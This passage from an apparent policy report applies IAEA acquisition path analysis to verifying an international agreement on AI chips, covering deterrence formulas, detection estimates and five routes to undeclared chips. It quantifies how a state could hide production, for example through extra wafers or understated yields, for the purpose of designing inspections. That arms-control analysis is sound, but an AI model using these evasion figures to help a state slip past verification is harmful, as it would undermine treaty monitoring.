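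In this model, every state would gain from cheating if it were sure to succeed. The inspectorate therefore doesn't have to judge which governments want nuclear weapons, but it also ignores anything it knows about them.

The payoffs lead to a simple condition for deterrence. Suppose that success on a path is worth *d* to the state, that detection would cost it *b*, and that the inspectorate detects the path with probability *p*. On average, cheating is then worth

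*d*(1 − *p*) − *bp*.

Compliance is worth nothing if there are no false alarms, so cheating does not pay once

*p* ≥ *d*/(*d* + *b*).

Listner and colleagues calculate *d* for each path by dividing the total for the most attractive path by that path's own total. In the example, this gives values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Only the ratio between *d* and *b* affects the condition, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change the result.

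| Path | Value of success, *d* | Detection needed if *b* = 10 | Detection needed if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Secret enrichment | 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Targets in the declared reactor | 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Everything in secret | 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The more attractive a path is, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter a state from taking it. This supports the IAEA's practice of setting higher path coverage goals for shorter paths. However, the chance needed depends heavily on how much the state would lose if it were detected. The plan in the previous section gave the agency a 75 per cent chance of detecting the spent-fuel path and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the path with targets. Both figures are high enough if *b* is 10, but if *b* is 1, the state would still gain by taking the spent-fuel path.

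Inspectors have little control over *b*. It depends on whether other governments would impose sanctions or use force, and on whether the state has a powerful ally that would protect it. A realistic model would give well-protected states a lower *b*, which would lead the agency to inspect them more, but the agency would then have to make the kind of political judgement its critics feared. Using the same *b* for every state avoids this but is less accurate.

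False alarms raise the required level because they make compliance less rewarding. If a false alarm lowers the state's payoff by *f* and happens with probability *α*, the condition becomes *p* ≥ (*d* + *fα*)/(*d* + *b*). With *b* at 10, *f* at 5 and *α* at 5 per cent, the required levels rise only slightly, from 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 to 0.51, 0.35 and 0.19.

A more serious weakness is that the formula for *d* compares each path with the state's own best one, so the best path has the same value in every state. A country that could separate plutonium within months would need no more detection on its best path than one that would have to build everything from scratch. The IAEA avoids this by measuring paths in years.

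### Detection at sites nobody has found

The game also requires a detection probability for every step, including steps at secret sites. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that no model exists for those steps, but they suggest four ways to get a figure, because without one the agency cannot explain why it spends a given share of its budget on searching for secret sites.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of detection is by analogy. The agency can have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation at a declared facility when all its measures are in place, so the analyst assumes that it would do equally well elsewhere if it used every available measure, and would have a 45 per cent chance if it used half of them. Listner and colleagues admit that these numbers are practically impossible to validate.

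Another option is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a state with a secret reprocessing plant has a 60 per cent chance of buying certain equipment abroad, and a state without one has a 5 per cent chance. Analysts who start with a 1 per cent probability that the plant exists should raise it to 11 per cent when they learn of a purchase. If they start with 10 per cent, they should raise it to 57 per cent. An agency that raised the alarm at 50 per cent would therefore react to the purchase only in the second case. It could treat all states alike by using the same starting probability for each, but Listner and colleagues concede that this would hardly reflect reality.

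Analysts could instead count past cases and divide the number of missed violations by the total. But few violations are known, and the agency cannot count those nobody has discovered. Iraq's secret programme would have been missing from such a count until 1991.

Finally, analysts could estimate the chance of error at each of the five stages of intelligence work (planning, collection, processing, analysis and distribution). If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of causing the agency to miss a violation, and the errors are independent, the overall chance of missing it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent. If the chance at each stage is 20 per cent, the overall chance is 67 per cent. This approach may show where the process is weak, but analysts would still have to guess the five probabilities.

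Pilat, Budlong-Sylvester and Stanbor, of Los Alamos, also say that the effectiveness of measures against undeclared activities is uncertain but may become clearer with experience. These probabilities affect the Jülich recommendations about inspection effort but not the list of paths. The recommendations are least reliable for the secret steps that the agency most needs to find.

### A trial with nuclear warheads

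The Jülich group has tried its method on several cases. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) uses it to rank the paths of a hypothetical state. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme as a case study.

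An exercise at Ispra, Italy, in November 2014 extended the approach from nuclear material to finished weapons. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes the exercise's imaginary treaty between two nuclear-armed states. The treaty capped each state's total number of warheads and allowed it to deploy no more than 500 of them. A working group of European safeguards specialists considered how one of the states might cheat. Each point in the network now represented a warhead's status, such as in reserve or deployed.

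On one path, the state loads warheads from its declared reserve onto aircraft it has also declared as reserves. The number of deployed warheads rises from 500 to 660, which is 32 per cent over the limit. The state builds nothing in secret, and its total stock stays the same. The warheads and the aircraft were both legal while in reserve, so inspectors would have to check how the state was using them as well as how many it had.

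The three measures of attractiveness worked less well for warheads than for nuclear material. Technical difficulty did little to distinguish the paths, because both states already knew how to build and deploy weapons. Cost might not matter much either, since existing defence budgets could cover many of the steps. The effect of time could depend on the state's aim. A government in a crisis might prefer a quick path, while one that wanted a hidden stockpile might prefer a slow path that was easier to conceal.

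The participants also had no equivalent of the significant quantity. One extra warhead among 500 might make no military difference, but finding it could indicate cheating on a larger scale. Allen and colleagues suggest that negotiators might need one quantity for detection and another for strategic stability. The second could shrink as the two sides disarmed.

Treaties between nuclear-armed states also permit some activities that a comprehensive safeguards agreement would forbid. Allen and colleagues keep these activities in the network but set their detection probability to zero, because inspectors do not need to monitor them. If a state may legally make weapons material in its military plants, it has little reason to misuse a civil reactor, so inspecting the reactor may be unnecessary.

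The imaginary treaty specified no inspection measures, so nobody could calculate the overall chance of detecting a path. Allen and colleagues still think the analysis can show where new measures would help most. An agreement on AI chips would also have to begin without an inspection record.

### Errors in estimating time

The IAEA ranks paths largely by estimates of how long they would take. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed proposed methods of path analysis and historical evidence about such estimates. They conclude that the estimates can be very uncertain and prone to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. Overestimating the time a path would take leads to too little inspection of it, and underestimating the time wastes inspectors' effort.

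An early Cold War forecast shows how large the error can be. In July 1948 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, after thirteen months rather than the forecast five years. Under the IAEA's present classes, an error of this size would move a path from near term to the border between medium and long term.

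Such an error could once have removed a path from the analysis altogether. In 2020, Bytchkov and Cooley reported in *IAEA Safeguards System* that the agency counted a path as technically plausible only if the state could acquire one significant quantity within five years. A group that estimated six years for a path that needed four would have ruled it out.

Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) found that assessments of technical capability may also be less objective than their supporters suggest. They propose a firmer basis for deciding which paths are plausible and a formal treatment of each technology's difficulty. They also want analysts to assess the uncertainty in their information and to have guidance on factors that the official list omits but could affect completion times.

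An algorithm would not necessarily remove the bias, because it would need the same estimates as inputs. Kim and colleagues call replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious and want evidence before anyone decides the matter. Stomps (2025) notes in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* that quantifying a path's feasibility requires measuring subjective characteristics, such as a state's operational capabilities, which may also change over time.

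### Why a state's cooperation is hard to score

Jill Cooley, who helped develop the IAEA's approach as a senior official there, later examined with Moran whether the agency could score the state-specific factors numerically. In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, they decided that the factors as a whole "cannot be meaningfully quantified", but they think the agency could use performance indicators for some elements.

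Mayhew is more optimistic about measuring cooperation objectively, though it is one of the most disputed factors, because the agency can measure how quickly a government reports and replies. But an overall score would also need weights, so someone would have to decide how many late reports are as serious as one refused visit. The cause may matter too, since a report can be late because the government is obstructive or because an office has too few trained staff. Cooley and Moran would normally have the agency begin by offering help, such as training. If the state was unwilling to improve, the director general could inform the board.

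They also argue that poor cooperation does not change the priority of a state's technical objectives. This guards against bias, because a government's unfriendliness should not by itself make its reactor look more dangerous.

Their account suggests that the separation is incomplete. They write that some states with an additional protocol lack the broader conclusion because the agency has found their cooperation deficient in important areas. They also say that the agency might give less priority to detecting diversion of spent fuel in a state that has the conclusion. Poor cooperation can therefore affect priorities indirectly, by delaying the conclusion. The agency can defend this difference in treatment, since it knows less about a state that withholds information. But it may still set different priorities for two states with identical reactors, partly because of their conduct.

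### What common standards can settle

The 2014 clarifications dealt mainly with which facts the agency may use and what legal powers it has, and less with how an evaluation group should turn those facts into a ranking. Six years later, Bytchkov and Cooley still found that the results of path analysis depended on each group's judgement of what a state could do and how long the state would need to develop the capabilities it lacked. They also thought it unclear how the agency assessed the state-specific factors.

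American laboratories had already begun working on common estimates. Schanfein, Rynes and colleagues (2019) examined how long a state would need to build and operate a secret reactor in *Natural Uranium Reactor Reference Document to Assist IAEA SEG Assessments*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis* tried to quantify a state's ability to set up and secretly run an undeclared facility of a given type.

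The standard processing times in the IAEA's revised procedure are the strongest response so far to the complaint about inconsistent groups. But they do not show how uncertain a group's judgement of a state's capabilities is, and they do not correct for uneven intelligence, because a group can compare the model facility only with the capabilities it knows about.

The allegations of bias are likely to be most serious in states without the broader conclusion. The revised procedure does not yet cover those states, so the quality of the ranking there still depends more on the individual group.

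Even the state concerned cannot see its own state-level approach, and Bytchkov and Cooley noted that nobody had independently assessed how effective and efficient these approaches were. They recommended that the Secretariat compare its existing approaches to see whether their objectives and measures were consistent. Independent experts could make the same comparison in confidence, using pairs of states with similar nuclear industries but different political relations with the agency's main funders. If the approaches differed, the experts could ask which technical fact explained the difference.

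## Five routes to undeclared AI chips, set out as acquisition paths

A nuclear acquisition path ends when the state has material in a form it could use in a weapon. For AI chips, the natural end point is a working cluster, meaning enough undeclared chips installed and powered in a place that inspectors do not monitor. The state cannot use the chips until it installs and powers them, and a path that ended at possession would leave out this step, which inspectors might detect. The analysis does not cover what the state then trains on the cluster, just as it does not cover weapon design in the nuclear case.

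Analysts also have to decide how many chips are enough, and existing proposals differ widely. The thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, converted into H100-equivalents, imply that Scher and colleagues would regulate clusters above 16. Miotti and colleagues would regulate clusters above about 100 and ban those above about 10,000, while Aguirre would regulate clusters above about 1,000 and ban those above about 100,000. The choice of threshold affects which routes are worth analysing. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, which a thief could carry off in a van, whereas 100,000 would require more than 1,600 wafers to make, even if every processor worked, and about 100 megawatts to run.

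### Translating the objectives

The IAEA's three generic objectives for states with comprehensive agreements have close equivalents for chips:

- to detect the diversion of declared chips and chip-making tools;
- to detect undeclared production at declared fabs;
- to detect undeclared fabs, tools and chips in the state as a whole.

The main change is to count chipmaking tools as well as material. Nuclear inspectors mostly keep accounts of material, but silicon wafers and process chemicals are harder to use this way than uranium because fabs use them to make every kind of chip. Lithography scanners are much scarcer and easier to count. Counting equipment also has a nuclear precedent. According to the IAEA, item-specific safeguards agreements can cover facilities, equipment and components as well as nuclear material.

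An agreement also has to define what states must declare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement that requires them to report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip and of the machines that make such chips. Chips of data-centre quality would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage sites and places that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would violate the agreement, so inspectors would not have to prove what its owner was doing with it.

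The definition could be narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Covering a whole state would therefore not require accounting for every phone and washing machine.

### The routes and their steps

No full acquisition path analysis for AI chips appears to have been published. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that there was no structured way to evaluate whether proposed agreements were enforceable.

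Path analysis starts from what the state would have to do and chooses instruments later, whereas much of the earlier work starts from the instruments available to inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) takes the IAEA's inspections, cameras, environmental sampling, satellite images and material accounts as its model, and proposes counterparts such as identity checks on cloud customers, tracking of critical components and audits of data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) groups verification into on-chip, off-chip and personnel-based layers.

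The table below uses the IAEA's format to combine Baker's list of ways to obtain undeclared chips with the production stages that other proposals would monitor. Each route's steps run down the table in rough order.

| Step | Routes that include it | Technical objective | Generic objective it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave existing chips out of the first declaration | Stockpiling | Detect chips missing from the first declaration | Undeclared items in the state |
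| Remove declared chips from a data centre, store, shipment or destruction site | Diverting chips | Detect the loss of declared chips | Diversion |
| Import scanners and other tools without reporting them | Importing tools | Detect undeclared tool imports | Undeclared items in the state |
| Make tools at home, or take them from a declared fab | Building a fab | Detect undeclared toolmaking and the loss of declared tools | Undeclared items in the state; diversion |
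| Build and equip a secret fab | Building a fab; importing tools | Detect undeclared fab construction | Undeclared items in the state |
| Process wafers in the secret fab | Building a fab; importing tools | Detect undeclared fab operation | Undeclared items in the state |
| Process extra wafers on a declared scanner | Misusing scanners | Detect undeclared production at a declared fab | Undeclared production at declared fabs |
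| Take the extra wafers out of the declared fab | Misusing scanners | Detect unreported shipments from the fab | Undeclared production at declared fabs |
| Obtain high-bandwidth memory | Misusing scanners; building a fab; importing tools | Detect undeclared supply of memory | Undeclared items in the state |
| Package and test the chips | Misusing scanners; building a fab; importing tools | Detect undeclared packaging and testing | Undeclared items in the state |
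| Run the chips in an unmonitored data centre | All five | Detect undeclared data centres | Undeclared items in the state |

A state that misuses a declared scanner already has legal machines, trained staff and regular suppliers, so it mainly has to hide the extra output. Baker would put instruments on the machines or their power supply to record how much the fab produces. Inspectors would also look for undeclared purchases of materials and check what leaves the site. The three measures work best together, because a fab that falsified its production records would still have to explain the materials it had used.

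A secret fab has no declared records to compare. Baker would instead rely on satellites and other intelligence tools, the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a specific suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today.

Importing tools is usually the first step in building a secret fab, since a scanner is of little use without a fab around it. Baker therefore treats undeclared purchases of machines as a sign of a secret fab rather than a separate way to get chips. They are still worth analysing separately for two reasons. First, the import happens at a border, perhaps years before the fab makes any chips, and the exporting country may have its own record of the sale. Second, the state could install the scanner in a hidden part of a declared fab, where inspectors could find it by checking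 the building against its declared design instead of searching the country for a secret fab.

A state could also import tools openly, build up its declared fabs and then leave the agreement. Every step would be legal until the withdrawal, so inspectors could meet all their technical objectives without finding a violation. The commentary in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, gives this as a reason to restrict tools more tightly than chips. It adds that chips last only a few years, while the capacity to make them can last much longer.

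Diversion begins with chips that inspectors already have on a register. They can choose identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. If *m* chips are missing from a register of *N*, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose the register contained all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count Koopmanschap and Barten use. If 10,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 4,650 random checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, they would need about 465,000. Random checks therefore take much more work to detect small diversions than large ones.

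An operator might claim that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere. To prevent this, Baker suggests that sites hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. He would also have cameras monitor chips in transit and inspectors watch old chips being destroyed. Alternatively, the agreement could require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete and then destroy them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored data centre.

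Diversion is already a practical problem for export controls. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. The amount of undetected smuggling is very uncertain, however, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*.

Random checks of registered chips, however many, would not reveal a stockpile that was never registered. The IAEA faced a similar problem in North Korea in 1992, when the country's first declaration appeared to be incomplete. Scher and colleagues propose examining sales records, because they think even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could check samples of these records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile,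 but a state that expected an agreement would have a reason to try.

### Steps that several routes share

Newly made processors need memory and packaging, whether they come from a declared fab or a secret one. Monitoring memory makers and packaging plants could therefore help inspectors on all three routes that involve new production. It would not help with diverted or stockpiled chips, because those are already finished.

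All five routes share only the last step, running the chips in an unmonitored data centre. The IAEA favours technical objectives that cover several paths, so this step would seem to deserve the most attention, but it may also be hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips, and could link several such clusters for one training run. They recommend tracking chips instead of data centres.

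Under the formula for a path's overall chance of detection, improving detection of the shared step tends to help most on paths with few other steps. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the data centre and a 50 per cent chance of detecting each earlier step, and that the steps are independent. They would detect stockpiling, which has one earlier step in the table, 60 per cent of the time, and the misuse of a scanner, which has four, 95 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of finding the data centre to 50 per cent would increase detection of stockpiling to 75 per cent, but detection of misuse to only 97 per cent.

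Better detection of data centres therefore helps most on the two short routes, where inspectors have few other chances to find undeclared chips. As in the nuclear example, the steps are probably not independent, so inspectors' advantage on the longer routes is likely to be smaller than in these figures.

A state could also run undeclared chips inside a declared data centre. According to Baker, it could mix them with declared chips in a server room, put them in an area that supposedly contains no chips, build a secret room for them, or move them from room to room during an inspection. As with the declared hot cell in the IAEA's example, inspectors already know where to go. They can count the chips, check identifiers and watch the exits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as feasible now, but says they take too much labour to scale easily and can't provide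 continuous monitoring.

Counting the routes that share a step also has a weakness, because the result depends on how analysts divide the routes. Detecting undeclared memory supply covers three of the five routes, but it would cover two of four if analysts treated importing tools and building a fab as a single route. The inspectorate would need a common rule for when two variations count as separate routes, or different teams could give the same objective different priorities.

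### How the routes compare with other lists

Baker's list and the three sub-problems of Koopmanschap and Barten divide the subject differently.

| Route | Baker's category | Koopmanschap and Barten's sub-problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing declared scanners | Under-reported production | Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition |
| Building undeclared fabs | Undeclared fabs | Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition |
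| Importing tools | A sign of undeclared fabs, or undeclared machines in declared fabs | Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition |
| Diverting chips | Diversion from data centres, storage, transit or destruction sites | Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition for new chips on their way to a monitored site; preventing escape for chips already there |
| Stockpiling | None | Detecting hidden capacity |

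Baker argues that his list of ways to obtain chips is complete because a chip at an undeclared location must either have been produced secretly or have left a declared location. This is true only if the first declaration included every existing chip. A chip made legally before the agreement and never declared fits neither description. His system might still detect such chips, because he also proposes measures for finding undeclared data centres, but an inspectorate that planned only from his list would set no objective for checking the first declaration.

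Koopmanschap and Barten avoid this gap by separating new chips from existing ones. Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition means ensuring that all new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities, and detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips outside them. They argue that if the inspectorate got all such new chips into monitored facilities, it would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Of the five paths, stockpiling is open only to a state that prepares before the agreement takes effect, while the other four remain open afterwards.

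However, their categories are too broad for planning inspections. The category of preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition covers both an extra shift at a declared fab and a secret fab hundreds of kilometres away. Inspectors would look for the extra shift with instruments and production records and for the secret fab with satellites and suppliers' accounts, so the two routes need separate technical objectives.

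Koopmanschap and Barten's remaining sub-problem, preventing escape from the control regime, also includes violations that involve no undeclared chips, such as an operator using declared chips in a monitored data centre for a forbidden training run. Similarly, on one path in the Ispra exercise, a state loaded declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft. The five routes leave out this kind of violation because the state acquires nothing, so an inspectorate would have to plan for it separately. They find that existing proposals concentrate on preventing escape and give less attention to the other two sub-problems, where most of the five routes belong.

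A country could also avoid acquiring chips by renting computing power abroad. Of the eight proposals compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

### Whole states or selected sites

The IAEA conducts acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive agreements. For states with voluntary offer or item-specific agreements, it uses a narrower method called diversion path analysis. This covers how a state could remove safeguarded material from a particular facility or misuse that facility, but not what the state could do elsewhere.

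The IAEA gives the example of an enrichment plant that a nuclear-weapon state has opened to inspection. The state could secretly remove the natural uranium that enters the plant, the enriched product, the depleted uranium left over, or uranium from the middle of the process. The analysts set a technical objective for detecting each removal. They don't consider whether the state has a second enrichment plant, because the agreement doesn't require it to declare one.

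A diversion path analysis of a fab could follow the same pattern. The state could remove finished processors, chips reported as rejects or partly processed wafers, or use unreported blank wafers to make extra chips. The analysis would cover the misuse of scanners at that fab and the diversion of its output. It would miss stockpiles, undeclared fabs and the tools imported for them, and the data centre where each route ends.

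The IAEA applies only this narrower analysis to the United States and China, even though both have additional protocols. It says it uses protocols with nuclear-weapon states partly to gather information that could strengthen its conclusions about other countries. An agreement on chips could similarly use American or Chinese export records to check a third country, but those records would not show whether the exporting country was hiding chips of its own.

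A chip agreement could use acquisition path analysis only if both countries accepted coverage of the whole state. Comprehensive nuclear agreements cover all peaceful nuclear activity on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Similar coverage for chips would include a data centre that a government secretly controlled abroad.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would need special arrangements because its political status is disputed. The IAEA has set a precedent by applying safeguards there, although it lists Taiwan separately from its count of states. It introduced a state-level approach for Taiwan in January 2008.

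There is some evidence that rival powers will accept intrusive measures. Baker points out that almost all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But the US-Soviet treaties limited particular weapons and their numbers without requiring either country to declare all its nuclear material, so they are a better precedent for inspecting declared fabs than for verifying that a country has no undeclared ones.

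Baker suggests starting with a limited system whose powers governments could extend later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A chip agreement could likewise begin with diversion path analysis at a few fabs in each country.

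A state could use the early years to stockpile chips from fabs that inspectors did not yet visit. The parties could reduce this risk by registering all new AI chips from the start, even if inspectors could at first check only some of the entries. Since chips last only a few years, any that escaped registration would gradually lose their value, whereas hidden plutonium would remain usable for decades.

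Military data centres could be harder to deal with. The comprehensive nuclear agreements apply only to peaceful activities, and the United States and China would probably both want a similar exemption for military computing. If a chip agreement included one, analysts would have to set the detection probability at military data centres to zero, as Allen and colleagues did for permitted activities in the Ispra exercise. A state could then run chips from any of the five routes in an exempt data centre, and inspectors would have no chance of detecting that last step.

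## The case for watching factories and tools first

If some data centres stay closed to inspectors, an agreement needs a way to detect undeclared chips at an earlier step. The earliest steps take place in fabs and at the companies that equip them. Scher and colleagues would put the tightest restrictions there because the capacity to make chips outlasts the chips.

Suppose chips last five years. A state that diverts 100,000 chips once has no useful ones left after five years, while a state with a secret fab that makes 100,000 a year has 500,000 by then and can keep that many for as long as the fab runs. Missing the fab is therefore a much more serious failure for an inspectorate than missing the diversion.

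### What Article VI would require

Under Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would coordinate monitoring at every plant that makes AI chips or might be able to. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Inspectors would also oversee the closure or conversion of monitored plants, when lithography scanners could easily go missing.

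The rules on transfers depend on the item and the buyer. "Advanced" chips are those made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one.

| Item | Transfers within or between member countries | Transfers to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Tools for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; the executive council must agree | Presumption of denial |
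| Other advanced chips, and tools for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The executive council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Before approving a transfer of tools, it would assess whether the buyer might divert them or leave the agreement. Since the rule also covers sales within a country, Washington could stop a Chinese toolmaker from supplying a Chinese fab, and Beijing could stop ASML from supplying Intel. Each government would gain a strong check on the other's expansion, but either could also block the routine replacement of worn-out machines during an unrelated dispute.

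The council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. With 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, each lasting five years, replacement alone would require fabs to make about four million a year. A country with a tenth of that capacity could leave the agreement and make 100,000 chips every three months. A production cap limits the stock a country holds when it leaves, but limits on tools also affect how fast it can add to that stock.

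Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The ban would sacrifice the benefits of permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check that fabs were not making AI chips.

### Extra wafers from a declared fab

A state that misuses a declared fab needs only a small share of its wafers. The share is

*N* / (*d* × *y* × *W*),

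where *N* is the number of H100-equivalents the state wants, *d* is the number of processors that fit on a wafer, *y* is the proportion that work (the yield), and *W* is the number of wafers the fab processes in a year.

About sixty processors the size of an H100's fit on a wafer, and 80 per cent is a reasonable assumption for the yield. For *W*, TSMC's original plan for its first fab in Arizona is a convenient reference. The company announced a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. The share needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents is then

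100,000 / (60 × 0.8 × 240,000) = 0.0087,

or about 0.9 per cent of the fab's output. If only 40 per cent of the processors worked, it would be 1.7 per cent.

The scanner time needed is also modest. The table covers clusters of different sizes and assumes that each wafer needs 80 exposures and that a scanner exposes 100 wafers an hour, well below the speed ASML advertises for its current DUV models.

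| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Wafers | Share of the fab's yearly output | Time on one scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | Less than 0.001% | Under an hour |
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.01% | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 210 | 0.09% | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 2,100 | 0.9% | 70 days |

A fab with twenty scanners could spread the 70 days across all of them, adding about 1 per cent to each scanner's yearly workload. Ordinary changes in maintenance and demand would hide an increase that small, so inspectors could not rely on production totals or electricity bills. A tamper-proof counter on each scanner would be more useful, because the fab would have to explain about 168,000 extra exposures. The fab might falsely claim they were for test wafers or repeated work, so inspectors would also need its purchase and shipping records.

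Watching a fab's gates would be harder than watching a missile plant's. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so 2,100 of them weigh about 270 kilograms and would fit in a van. Inspectors at a fab would have to check small vehicles and parcels as well as lorries.

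The fab could also obtain the chips without processing extra wafers, by understating its yield. Suppose it makes AI processors on half of its 240,000 wafers. Those wafers have room for 7.2 million processors, so the fab could hide 100,000 working ones by reporting a yield 1.4 percentage points too low.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty at plants that handle plutonium in liquid form. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Processors are easier to account for because they are separate objects. Every place on a wafer ends up as a working processor or a reject, so inspectors who received all the rejects could count them and retest a random sample. The draft agreement would support this approach because it treats a defective chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

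An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 of them need eight million gigabytes. If the state could not make this memory in secret, it would have to deceive inspectors at a memory plant as well as at the fab.

A well-run fab can still supply the wrong customer. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese companies, despite American export controls (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). It attributes the failure to TSMC's checks on its end customers. A counter on a scanner would not have helped, because TSMC had no need to hide the wafers from its own records. Inspectors would have had to follow the chips to the buyer.

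### Building a fab in secret

TSMC's Arizona fab shows roughly what an openly built plant requires. When the company announced it in May 2020, it planned to spend about $12 billion and create more than 1,600 direct jobs. Construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024. A fab of this size draws roughly 100 megawatts. If a secret fab took a state as long to build, the IAEA's scheme would class that path as medium term. Misusing an existing fab would be near term, because processing the wafers takes only months.

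Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If an agreement lowered its compute threshold, a state could violate it with a smaller and simpler fab, which might be feasible to build in secret. Even then, they say, the fab would be larger and easier to detect than a hidden data centre at the same threshold. They conclude that inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost the ability to find hidden fabs.

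They give no figures for the fab, and a rough calculation supports only part of their argument. A state needs 175 wafers a month to make 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the Arizona fab's planned capacity. If electricity use shrank in proportion, the secret fab would draw about one megawatt. The real figure would be several times higher, because a cleanroom needs filtered air and stable temperatures however few wafers it processes, but probably still far below the 100 megawatts that the finished chips would consume. Electricity use could therefore reveal a large data centre more easily than the fab that made its chips.

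A fab's need for equipment and skill does not shrink in proportion to its size. Even a tiny fab needs at least one of each type of machine the process requires, including scanners, etching and deposition tools, and instruments for finding defects. It also needs masks, very pure chemicals and engineers who have run such a process before. A new fab usually spends a long time on trial wafers before many of its chips work. SMIC has had government support and no need to hide its fabs, yet Patel and colleagues put it about five years behind TSMC and report rumours of poor yields for large chips.

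A secret fab may still need only one or two advanced scanners. Suppose it got half as many working processors from each wafer as in the earlier example, and each was half as fast. It would need 8,400 wafers a year to make 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would keep one scanner busy for about three-quarters of the year. The state would probably want a spare in case of breakdowns. If inspectors lost track of two scanners, the state would have enough lithography capacity for a large violation, although it would still need the rest of the fab.

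Koopmanschap and Barten may therefore be right that a fab is easier to find, but the most useful evidence would come from its suppliers. Inspectors could ask toolmakers where every scanner is, who services it and who orders its spare parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that if the United States cut off sales and service of all equipment with American content, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months. A secret fab with imported tools would need the same parts and would have to get them unnoticed.

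Nuclear safeguards have a mixed record of detecting undeclared facilities. Baker finds that the older system repeatedly missed them. In every case, though, other governments or inspectors discovered the associated weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. He knows of no major failure by the stronger system that followed, but he cannot count facilities that nobody has found.

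### Tools that cross a border

Export controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can keep chipmaking tools from a rival. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. Patel and colleagues describe several ways around the rules as they stood in October 2024.

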